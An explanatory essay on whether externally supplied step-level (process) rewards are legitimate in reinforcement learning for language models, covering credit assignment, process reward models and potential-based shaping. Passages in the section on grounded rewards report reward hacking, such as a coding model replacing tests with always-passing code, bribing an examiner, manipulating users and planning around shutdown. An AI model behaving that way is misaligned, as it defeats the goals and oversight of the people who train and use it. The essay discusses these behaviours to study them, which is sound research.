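# Can Process Rewards Supplied from Outside Be Legitimate in Reinforcement Learning?

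## What is a process reward, and what could make one legitimate?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, known as the agent or the learner, takes actions, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. The method first became famous through game-playing programs. Since about 2022, AI companies have also used it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

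An outcome reward is a reward for the result of a whole attempt, such as a correct final answer to a maths problem. A process reward is a reward for an intermediate step, such as one line of the working. Outcome rewards do not show which steps deserve credit for the result. Process rewards seem to solve this problem by putting a number on every step, but those numbers need a source. A number may be an estimate of how much the step helped, or it may record the approval of a person or a model trained on people's judgements. These are different quantities, and they can differ for the same step.

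### A solver and its first step

Suppose a language model solves maths problems step by step, earning a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. On one problem, its chance of success is 0.5. With probability 0.4, its first step is sound, and its chance of success rises to 0.8. With probability 0.3, the step only restates the problem, and the chance stays at 0.5. With probability 0.3, the step contains an error, and the chance drops to 0.1.

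The standard vocabulary, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out formally, fits this case easily. The learner's policy, written π(a|s), is its rule for acting: the probability of taking action a in situation s. Here the policy for the first step is the trio 0.4, 0.3, 0.3. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment to the end of the attempt, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less:

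$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value of a situation is the return to expect from it if the learner follows its policy. The action value, Q, is the same expectation after a particular action:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

With no discounting and a single reward of 1 at the end, value is just the chance of success. The figures agree with each other: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.5, the solver's value at the start. The advantage of an action is the difference between the two quantities, or how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that spot:

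$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The last column below shows the marks of a judge who reads each step and gives it 1 if it is mathematically correct and 0 if it is not.

| First step | Probability | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 1 |
| Restating the problem | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Error | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |

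The advantages, weighted by their probabilities, always average to zero. An advantage measures a step relative to the solver's average behavior. If the solver always took the sound step, its value at the start would rise to 0.8 and the advantage of that step would fall to 0, even though the step would be just as good.

### How outcomes turn into credit

A real learner starts without any of the numbers in that table. It has only finished attempts, each right or wrong, and must work backwards from them to estimate how much each step contributed to the outcome. This is called the credit assignment problem. Pignatelli and colleagues quote Marvin Minsky, who raised it in 1961: "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". They treat credit as a function that takes a context, an action and a goal, and returns the action's influence on reaching that goal. A step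 therefore has credit only relative to a particular goal.

They also give a toy case in which an agent's first move alone determines the result. After a correct first move, every later move is part of a perfect attempt but doesn't affect the result, since any other move would have led to the same one. So a step can be correct and still earn no credit, which is roughly true of the restatement.

The most direct way to estimate credit is the Monte Carlo method, in which the policy finishes the problem many times from the point just after the step. If K of N continuations succeed, K/N estimates the chance of success from that point. This estimate is unbiased but noisy. With eight continuations from the start and eight from after the sound step, the estimate of the solver's true advantage of 0.3 has a typical error of about 0.23, so a single estimate could easily miss it. More continuations reduce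 the error but require more computation, which must be repeated at every step.

Temporal-difference learning avoids the repeated runs by training a second predictor, often called a critic, to guess the value of each situation. It then compares successive guesses:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

After the sound step no reward has arrived yet, but the predicted chance of success has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, so δ is +0.3, exactly the advantage. The learner can therefore credit the step before the attempt ends, but if the critic's predictions are bad, the credit will be bad too. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes a common compromise called generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the later δ's with shrinking weights. A setting, λ, controls how quickly the weights shrink. The method relies mostly on the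 critic when λ is near 0 and mostly on the actual results, which are noisy, when λ is near 1.

Credit then has to change behaviour. The policy gradient, the usual rule for this, raises the probability of each action in proportion to its advantage:

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here J is the policy's expected return, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters. Many language-model systems use a cruder version of the rule. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of attempts at one problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and assigns the result to every token (word or word fragment) in that attempt. The solver's average is near 0.5, so each step of a successful attempt gets +0.5 and each step of a failed one gets −0.5. An error followed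 by a lucky recovery therefore gets +0.5. Although the credit is wrong in every single attempt, it is right on average over many attempts, with the error getting 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.4 and the sound step getting 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3.

Averages take a lot of data when attempts are long. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote about 23,000 tokens per problem on a hard competition, and that agents working through software tasks can exceed 100,000. With a single verdict of right or wrong on a whole attempt, a pivotal decision gets the same credit as a bit of formatting, which is the practical reason for wanting to score each step.

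### What a judge's score does instead

The judge in the table, by contrast, reads the step and checks whether it is correct, without using any outcome. The restatement scores 1 because nothing in it is false. Such a score is a human-set target that reflects what a judge approves of and doesn't measure what the step contributed.

If these scores replace the advantages in the policy gradient, and each step counts only its own score, the solver changes in a different direction. In the simplest kind of policy, which keeps one adjustable preference for each option, the push on an option equals its probability times its reward's difference from the average, which is negative when the reward is below average. Real success rates give pushes of +0.12 for the sound step, 0 for the restatement and −0.12 for the error. The judge's scores average 0.7 and give pushes of +0.12, +0.09 and −0.21. The sound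 step gets the same push either way, but the judge's scores also make restating the problem more common, while outcome training leaves the preference for it unchanged.

The labels depend heavily on what the judge is asked. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes step labels with three classes: correct (+1), neutral (0) and incorrect (−1). A judge who labelled the restatement neutral would return +1, 0 and −1. The signs would match the advantages, but the sizes would not, because the error hurts the solver more than the sound step helps. The match in signs also depends on instructions that ask the judge to assess usefulness as well as truth.

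Researchers disagree over what a process reward should measure. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that it should measure progress, meaning how much a step changes the chance of reaching a right answer. Their aim is correct final answers, and they point out that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to find one. Rewarding steps for correctness would discourage some of this useful exploration. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, are concerned instead with flawed working. Language models regularly reach right answers through it, and a signal based on final answers fails to catch the flaws. The choice of measure depends on whether the working matters in itself, as in a mathematical proof, or only as a route to the answer, as in a multiple-choice exam.

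David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, describe the contrast in terms of value functions. In a passage quoted in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, they wrote that training on human feedback "side-stepped the need for value functions by invoking human experts". There is a separate dispute over whether such training should still be called reinforcement learning.

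### Who supplies the signal, and what it measures

Who supplies a signal is a separate question from what the signal measures. The supplier may be the environment (a game's score), a program (an answer checker), a person, or a model trained on people's judgements. The signal may measure contribution to the outcome, correctness, or only approval. The contrast between credit and targets therefore doesn't quite match the contrast between real consequences and human opinion.

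The answers can be combined in almost any way. A proof-checking program's mark for a single line doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it measures only correctness, so a true line that leads nowhere still passes. A chess coach who reckons that a move raised the winning chances from 50% to 80% is estimating the move's contribution. That human estimate may be poor, but contribution is the right thing to estimate if the aim is to assign credit.

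The term "process reward model" (PRM) is used for models trained to score the steps of an attempt, but the scores can measure different things. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), a PRM approximates the probability that the current policy will finish correctly, which it learns from K/N counts (K correct completions out of N sampled). In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a PRM predicts whether a step is correct, though a footnote acknowledges that others use the term for something closer to a value function. *AgentPRM* (2025) combines the chance of eventual success, which it calls promise, with a measure of how successive steps depend on one another, which it calls progress. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) has the loosest definition, which includes any function, trained or not, that splits an attempt into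 steps and gives each a reward. Knowing that a developer "used a PRM" is therefore not enough to determine what the learner was rewarded for.

Zhang at one point calls PRMs "fundamentally a credit assignment mechanism". That is fair for a model trained on counts of successful continuations, but not for a judge who gives the restatement full marks. Elsewhere, the survey warns against combining predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into one number called credit, and it classes PRMs and judges as stand-ins until someone has checked them against actual continuations.

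An experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who built PRMs at Alibaba, shows that labels made from future success are a poor guide to whether a step is correct. They trained separate models on Monte Carlo labels, which are made this way (860,000 samples), on another language model's verdicts about the same solutions, and on human labels (264,000 samples). On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution, the human labels did best by a wide margin, with an average score of 56.5, against 46.5 for the language model's verdicts and 40.1 for Monte Carlo. When the task was to pick the best of eight finished answers, Monte Carlo beat the human labels, 65.9% to 64.9%. That one-point lead is too small to support much of a conclusion, especially since simple majority voting among the eight answers beat both with 66.2%.

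The solver example shows why. In one version of their Monte Carlo labels, a step counted as correct if any one of eight continuations reached the right answer. After the solver's error, each continuation has a 0.1 chance of success, so the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. This rule would therefore label the error correct more often than not.

### Three senses of "legitimate"

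People who call a process reward sound, or object to it, may have any of three standards in mind.

One standard is that a process reward is legitimate if the policies that are best with the step rewards added are still best by the intended goal. The judge's scores can fail this standard. If a designer adds them up over an attempt, a solver that restates the problem ten times collects 10 points, while a right answer earns 1. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* that using the advantages of any policy as step rewards keeps the same best policy, whereas using action values (the Q above) can change it. The standard can only be applied once the intended goal has been stated. If a user wants a right answer reached by valid reasoning, a reward for right answers alone misses that goal, and a step reward that changes the best policy may correct that.

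A second standard is accuracy of credit, which means that the reward on a step matches what the step contributed, regardless of the effect on the best policy. A loose match gets only the sign right, a closer one puts the steps in the right order, and the closest also gets the size right. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that leading PRMs often overestimate the chance of eventual success when their scores are read as probabilities. Such a model can still rank steps correctly if the inflation doesn't change the order of the scores.

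Accuracy also depends on the reference point. The sound step is worth +0.3 compared with the solver's average behaviour and +0.7 compared with the error. It matters, too, which policy finishes the problem. Setlur and colleagues note that a very capable solver can succeed from almost anywhere, so nearly every step, even a useless one, has an advantage of about zero under its policy. In some cases, no amount of recorded data can show whether an action helped. Zhang constructs one in which a hidden coin flip determines the agent's action and every recorded attempt succeeds. The data are equally consistent with the action having helped or hurt, and only rerunning the attempt with the other action could show which.

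By the remaining standard, a process reward is legitimate if it creates incentives that are acceptable to those affected, under a judge with the standing to set them. Suppose the solver finds a leaked answer key and copies from it, raising its chance of success from 0.5 to 1. The copying has an advantage of +0.5, which is exactly the right credit for the stated outcome. Most people running an exam would still want the step punished, and accurate credit for right answers cannot do that. An examiner has the standing to set incentives in an exam, and a hospital has it over how its software handles patients' records. It is less clear who has it when a language model trained on paid raters' labels scores the reasoning of another model that millions of people use.

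Claims about incentives can hold or fail independently of the other two standards. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) suggests that scoring steps one by one can avoid tampering incentives, which are reasons for the learner to interfere with how it is graded. That could be true even if the judge credits steps badly. A reward can also leave the best policy unchanged while its individual step scores are meaningless, and a judge with every right to set the rules can misread a line of algebra.

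## Does a reward written by humans stop the training from being reinforcement learning?

A supervised learner is given the right answer and copies it, whereas a reinforcement learner has to find out by trial and error what earns a higher reward. If a judge marks every line of a maths solution, one could argue that the training should not be called reinforcement learning. On this view, the judge has already done the hardest part of the problem by deciding which lines deserve credit. The learner only has to write lines that the judge approves of, so it imitates the judge and discovers nothing of its own.

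*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 paper by Silver and Sutton, gives this objection its best support. It contrasts human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen what it leads to, with grounded reward, which measures what the action did in the environment. An expert who rates a health assistant's advice is prejudging it, while the user's resting heart rate some months later is a grounded signal. Silver and Sutton think prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the learner can't discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. They imagine an agent trained on the reasoning and expert answers of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem by appeal to spirits. It took experiments to correct such ideas, and more expert approval would not have helped. Their example of learning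 from grounded rewards is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system.

However, they still describe training on human feedback as RL, calling it "human-centric RL", and they define a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error. They criticize training on human feedback for leaving out useful parts of the theory and limiting what the learner can become.

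### The argument from learnability

The usual reply to the objection starts from the algorithms, which can learn from a human's numbers as well as from any others. Pushed as far as a defender of process rewards might like, it goes:

1. A reinforcement learning algorithm takes its reward as given and works the same way whoever wrote it.
2. People write outcome rewards as well as step rewards.
3. A learner scored on its steps still has to find out by trial and error which steps score well.
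4. So training on human-written step rewards can be reinforcement learning.
5. Any reward that such an algorithm can learn from is legitimate.
6. So human-written step rewards are legitimate.

Everything down to line 4 holds up. Line 5 is false, which leaves line 6 without support.

The claim about algorithms is easiest to see in Q-learning, a standard method in which the learner keeps an estimate of each action value Q. After acting, it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

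$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big[r_t + \gamma \max_b Q_t(s_{t+1},b)\big]$$

The update uses only the value of the reward r, so it is the same whether a thermometer or a person produced that value. The proof that Q-learning eventually finds the best policy doesn't depend on the reward's source either. It does require the reward to follow a fixed rule, so it covers a judge with steady standards but not one who grows stricter during training. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes reinforcement learning theory as "completely insensitive to the source of rewards", apart from requiring that rewards have a limited size. The paper calls this a strength because it makes the theory general, and a weakness because it puts off the question of what the rewards should be.

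People write outcome rewards too. Programmers write the test suites that coding models have to pass, and somebody enters the reference answer that an answer checker looks for. People invented chess and decided that checkmate wins. People also wrote the software for AlphaProof's proving system. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats it as normal for the user to define the reward to encourage some desired behaviour. Singh and colleagues point out that even an animal's reward signals are generated by its own body, for example in the dopamine system, and that evolution determined which events would count as rewarding. If outside authorship disqualified a reward, it is hard to see which rewards would still qualify.

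Whoever wrote the rules of chess does not judge each move. Once the rules are fixed, the reward depends on what happens in the game. This is a fair objection, but it concerns whether the reward depends on consequences and has little to do with whether a human wrote it. Silver and Sutton accept that people can supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty is giving one, while an expert who reads the recipe and predicts a good cake is prejudging the result.

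The distinction between prejudgement and consequences is also separate from the one between outcome and process rewards. An expert's mark for a complete piece of health advice is an outcome reward because it covers the whole attempt, but it is still prejudgement if nobody has followed the advice yet. A step score calculated by running eight continuations and counting the successes is a process reward that depends entirely on consequences.

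### What is left for the learner to discover

A score for a step also gives the learner much less information than an answer does. The learner finds out how good the judge thought the line was but not which line to write instead, so it has to come up with alternatives and try them.

A learner that maximises the sum of its scores still has a credit assignment problem. Take the maths solver from the previous section, whose judge gives 1 to a sound first step, 1 to a restatement of the problem and 0 to an error. Suppose the solver's next line earns a 1 with probability 0.9 after the sound step, 0.7 after the restatement and 0.2 after the error. The expected totals over the two lines are then 1.9, 1.7 and 0.2. The judge gave the sound step and the restatement the same mark, but the sound step is worth more because it makes later approval more likely. The solver can only learn this from experience.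 It is learning by trial and error how to earn approval, whether or not anyone wanted it to learn that.

The credit problem disappears if the designer trains each step on its own score alone. The learner still has to try different steps and compare their scores, so some trial and error remains. It could learn by copying only if the judge wrote out the correct step.

The judge limits what the solver can learn, but less than imitation would, because the judge only has to recognise a good step, not think of it. Suppose the solver occasionally tries a strange-looking substitution that raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.95. If the judge could never have thought of the substitution but can see that it is valid, it scores 1 and training makes the substitution more common. The solver has then gone beyond what the judge could do alone. If the judge can't see the point and scores it 0, training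 makes it rarer, although rewards for right answers would have made it more common. For a mathematical proof, what the judge can recognise may be far beyond what it can produce. The gap is probably smaller for a treatment plan or a business strategy, since it is hard to tell a good plan from a plausible one before trying it.

### Can a person's goal be written as a reward?

Defenders of human-written rewards can also appeal to Sutton's reward hypothesis, which states that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. If so, someone with a goal for a learner can in principle express it in rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when the hypothesis is true.

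They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the full record of what the learner observed and did, and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from classical utility theory:

- The person can compare any two options.
- The preferences do not run in a circle.
- Mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference.
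- For any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

Their fifth condition is new and concerns time. Putting the same step t in front of two histories may shrink the gap between them by some factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it can't reverse which of them is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there is a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step such that

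$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where t · h is step t followed by history h, and u is a utility that ranks all the options as the person does. The person with the preferences need not be the learner. In a version for "objective goals", a designer holds the preferences, a separate agent does the learning, and the designer may see things that the agent can't. Formally, then, a person who writes rewards for a machine is an ordinary case.

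The fifth condition can easily fail when the steps are lines of reasoning. Imagine a marker who accepts either of two notations in a proof but dislikes switching between them. Which notation is better in the second line then depends on the first line, and no fixed score for a line taken alone can express that. A judge who reads the whole attempt so far has no such difficulty. With only the first four conditions, Bowling and colleagues note, a suitable reward is the change in utility that the new step brings:

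$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

If an empty history counts as 0, these changes add up to the utility of the whole attempt. So rewarding each step is not inherently suspect. If an examiner wants valid working as well as a right answer, the examiner can deduct points as soon as the solver makes an error, and that penalty is part of the goal itself.

Some goals don't fit even this more flexible version. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that may not be comparable, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that representing goals with a single number rules out goals of this kind from the start. The same problem can come up in marking. If a judge has no view on whether a rigorous but obscure line is better than a clear but loose one, the scores will still rank them in an order that doesn't reflect the judge's view.

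The theorem has a more serious limit for anyone defending an actual process reward. It proves that some reward matches a person's preferences, if they are coherent, but not that the scores actually assigned are that reward.

### A learnable reward can still be a bad one

The fact that an algorithm can learn from a reward does not make the reward legitimate, because an algorithm that can learn from any reward can also learn from a terrible one. If the rewards for winning and losing at chess were swapped, the same method, with the same guarantee of convergence, would learn to lose expertly. Better test results are not conclusive either, since some language models improve at maths even under rewards that have little to do with correctness.

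Singh and colleagues varied the reward in an experiment while keeping the learning algorithm the same. A simulated animal lived for 75,000 time steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every time step on which it wasn't hungry, and a meal stopped its hunger for only one step. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The animal learned from each function by Q-learning.

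The simplest fitness-based reward, which was positive when the animal was fed and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best reward function gave −0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, and positive amounts when it was fed. The difference of 0.04 acted as a small penalty for thirst, which gave the animal a reason to drink even though drinking had no value in itself. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a thirst penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Some reward functions penalized thirst so heavily that the animal drank plenty and ate too little.

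This supports process rewards in one respect, because an outside reward for an intermediate step with no value of its own served the goal better than a reward for the goal alone. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) give the learner's limitations as one reason such rewards can help. For example, a designed reward can make up for having too little computing power to plan perfectly.

Learnability, however, can't explain which of the 3,240 rewards were good, because the animal learned by the same method under all of them. To tell them apart, the researchers needed a separate measure of success. They define the optimal reward for a learner A as the one with the highest expected fitness:

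$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here h is the history that results when the learner adapts to an environment using reward r, F is the fitness of that history, and the average is over the environments the learner might face. Line 5 of the argument needs to become something like "a reward is good if learning from it leads to behaviour that serves the designer's goal well". This is much harder to establish. On a small grid, the researchers could count meals and try thousands of rewards. A company training a language model can afford few full training runs, and its equivalent of F may be something like "helpful and honest answers", which is far harder to measure than meals.

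### Does grounding the reward make it the right one?

If human scores can be wrong, one alternative is to take the reward from the world. Silver and Sutton propose this, with a person still in charge of choosing the reward. A user might ask an assistant to "improve my fitness", and the system would build a reward from heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. For someone learning Spanish, it could use exam results. The system would then adjust the mix of signals over time based on the user's satisfaction.

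Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on reinforcement learning agents, replied in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* that a signal can come from the environment and still be the wrong thing to maximise. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can score well by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward is a Spanish exam result, the agent can bribe or threaten the examiner. A coding model rewarded for passing tests can replace them with code that always reports success. These rewards all measure real events and involve no human prejudgement, but in each case the designer cared about something else.

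Silver and Sutton argue that user feedback would let people correct a badly chosen reward by trial and error, before a system told to make paperclips had used up the Earth's resources, though they admit there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. Byrnes replies that if the user's satisfaction is itself part of the reward, a capable agent can gain by pressuring or manipulating the user. He also argues that if every available mixture of signals leads to dangerous behaviour, even with a hundred signals to combine, a clever way of choosing among the mixtures doesn't help.

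The second answer depends on every mixture being bad. Byrnes supports that with examples and a challenge to write down a reward he can't find a way to game, but these don't prove it. His most alarming cases also assume future agents far more capable than the systems that existed when he wrote in 2025, able to coerce people and plan around being switched off. For the systems of that time, he thought the usual cycle of noticing bad behaviour, changing the reward and retraining worked well. The paint shaker example doesn't depend on such assumptions, and it is enough to show that someone still has to choose what a grounded reward measures and can choose wrongly.

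Byrnes adds that even a well-chosen reward may not produce a learner that pursues it. A learner that plans ahead compares plans using its learned estimate of value, and in unfamiliar situations that estimate can differ from the reward. His example is a person who never tries an addictive drug because the prospect looks bad, even though taking it would be rewarding. In a later essay, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he suggests a trade-off. Shaping a learner's desires too closely to the reward mainly risks the learner gaming the reward, while shaping them too loosely makes them depend more on chance events in training.

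The two sides also disagree about whether the ceiling is bad. Silver and Sutton want learners to find strategies that no human rater would have approved, because new knowledge would come from those strategies. Byrnes points out that other researchers at Google DeepMind, who work on rewarding each step by how useful an overseer expects it to be, treat strategies that people can't understand as a danger to avoid. He suspects that their restriction is too limiting for very powerful AI, but he agrees that lifting it makes the system less safe.

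## When do added step rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They added a reward for heading towards the goal but no penalty for heading away from it. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because part of every lap earned the reward. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) mentions similar failures, such as a football robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

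The designers had sensible goals, but their step rewards changed which behaviour scored highest. Several theorems pick out step rewards that can't do this.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to a short road where four positions lead to a goal worth 100 points. Each move loses 1 point, and each forward move earns a bonus of 3. Riding straight to the goal earns 2 points for each of the first three moves and then 100, for a total of 106. Moving forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the rider can repeat this forever, so after 107 repetitions it has earned more than it would from the direct ride. Subtracting 3 points for every backward move fixes the problem, because going forward and back then loses 2 points, the same as without the bonus.

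### Paying for changes of position

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this cure into a general method in 1999, known as potential-based shaping. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which attaches a number to every situation, and pays the learner for changes in that number. On moving from situation s to situation s′, the learner receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

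where γ is the learner's discount factor. On Klassen's road γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to the heights in a landscape. A walker who returns to the same spot has gained no height, however long the walk was.

The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over an attempt that passes through situations s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_N, the potential of every situation in between enters once with a plus sign, when the learner arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out what remains:

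$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The learner doesn't influence the starting situation, so subtracting Φ(s₀) can't favour one policy over another. If the potential is 0 wherever an attempt ends, the other term is 0. Every attempt from the same start then has its original return minus the same constant, so all policies keep their original ranking.

Klassen also goes through a proof that works one situation at a time. The best achievable action value, Q*, equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

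$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is the same equation for the task with shaping, and its solution is Q* − Φ. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a situation by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. The same shift applies to the values of any policy, so every advantage is unchanged.

This holds whether or not Φ is sensible. Even if a judge assigned potentials at random, the best policy would not change.

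### Where an attempt ends

Without the condition on endings, shaping can change which choice is best. In an example from Grześ, the learner is in a state with potential 0 and chooses between two endings. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the totals are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the ending with no reward has the higher total whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

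This problem is especially serious for language models because an attempt can end in very many different texts. Suppose a judge marks a maths solver's partial solutions out of 10 for how convincing they look, starting from 0. The solver's reward is each change in the mark, plus 1 for a right answer. A clumsy right solution that ends with a mark of 3 earns 4 points in total, fewer than the 9 earned by a polished wrong solution that ends with a mark of 9.

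Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final move. This doesn't solve the problem, because the learner then keeps the potential of the second-to-last situation. Setting the potential to 0 wherever an attempt stops, including at a time or length limit, does solve it. The polished wrong solution then loses its 9 points on the last step and totals 0, while the clumsy right one totals 1. Klassen's road can have a potential of 9 at the goal without changing the best behaviour because it has only one ending, so every completed ride gains the same 9 points.

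Because of the repayment, even a correct solution can receive a negative reward for its last step. If the solution had reached a mark of 9, that step receives 1 − 9 = −8. This doesn't mislead a learner that maximises the total reward, because it has already collected the 9. But a learner trained only on each step's own reward would have a reason never to finish.

### How necessary is the condition?

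Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that the potential-based form is both sufficient and necessary for leaving the solution unchanged in games with several players, where the solution is a set of policies that no player gains by abandoning alone. They model the proof of necessity on the one that Ng, Harada and Russell gave for a single learner. The form is necessary in a fairly weak sense. If a step reward is not a change in potential, there may be some environment, with some original reward, in which adding it changes the solution, but that need not be the designer's own environment.

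The first step of the solver from the earlier sections can be sound (chance of success 0.8 afterwards), a restatement of the problem (0.5) or an error (0.1). A permanent bonus of 0.01 for the sound step is not potential-based, because no later reward cancels it. It still leaves the best policy unchanged, since the sound step was already the best. On a problem where restating gave a chance of success 0.005 higher than the sound step, the same bonus would change the best policy.

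A designer who does not know how the environment works therefore needs the potential-based form to be sure that added rewards leave the best policies unchanged. Knowing how it works allows a wider range of reward changes, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

### A judge's score as a first guess

If shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it can only help by changing how the learner gets there. Wiewiora compares a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its estimated action values, and proves that the two make identical updates given the same experiences. They also behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between estimates, as nearly all such learners do.

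For a learner that stores estimated values, a judge's score used as a potential is a first guess at how good each situation is, which experience gradually corrects. By contrast, a human-set target given as an ordinary reward keeps influencing the learner however much evidence accumulates against it. Potentials are therefore an attractive way for outsiders to contribute what they know, but Wiewiora's proof covers only this kind of learner, not the policy-gradient training of a large language model.

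Learning is much easier when the potential is a good guess at the true value of each situation under the best policy. If the guess is exact, the shaped value is 0 everywhere and the learner has very little left to work out. Ng, Harada and Russell tested the idea on a grid where each move succeeded 80% of the time and earned a reward of −1. According to Klassen, they estimated a square's value as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Forbes and colleagues report that using estimates like this as potentials sped up learning.

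Under the theorem, the best policy stays the same, but a training run still has to find it, and a bad guess can make that much harder. Wiewiora notes that if the initial estimates are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the size of the problem to reach the goal even once. *RECREG* (2026) reported tests of two potential-based schemes on a small grid world. The one that generated its potentials automatically made learning slightly unstable and left the main algorithm with a suboptimal policy. It also drove a second algorithm to the safest possible behaviour, which earned no reward. The other scheme improved both algorithms.

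People also tend to judge moves rather than positions, and advice about moves is harder to turn into a potential. Forbes and colleagues report that a method published in 2015 seemed to make almost any step reward safe, until other researchers proved in 2022 that it works only for the first action of an attempt, so later actions could still be wrong by the original reward. Advice about moves is easier to use with language models, because the situation is the whole text so far and a score for that text can reflect the latest line. Potentials can also change over time, so a company can retrain its scoring model between attempts and the best behaviour is still guaranteed to stay the same.

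### Dividing up the outcome reward

Potential-based shaping adds rewards that later cancel. Another approach instead divides the outcome reward among the steps of the attempt that earned it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) build their theory on this idea in *RUDDER*. They call two versions of a task return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. If the step rewards of each attempt add up to its original outcome reward, the two versions are return-equivalent and so have the same best policies.

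Most judges' labels fail this condition, which is easy to check. For example, the labels of a wrong solution with nine correct lines add up to 9, although its outcome reward is 0. A judge can still decide how to divide the outcome reward among the solver's steps. If a right answer earns 1 point, the step rewards must then add up to 1, even if the solver adds unnecessary steps.

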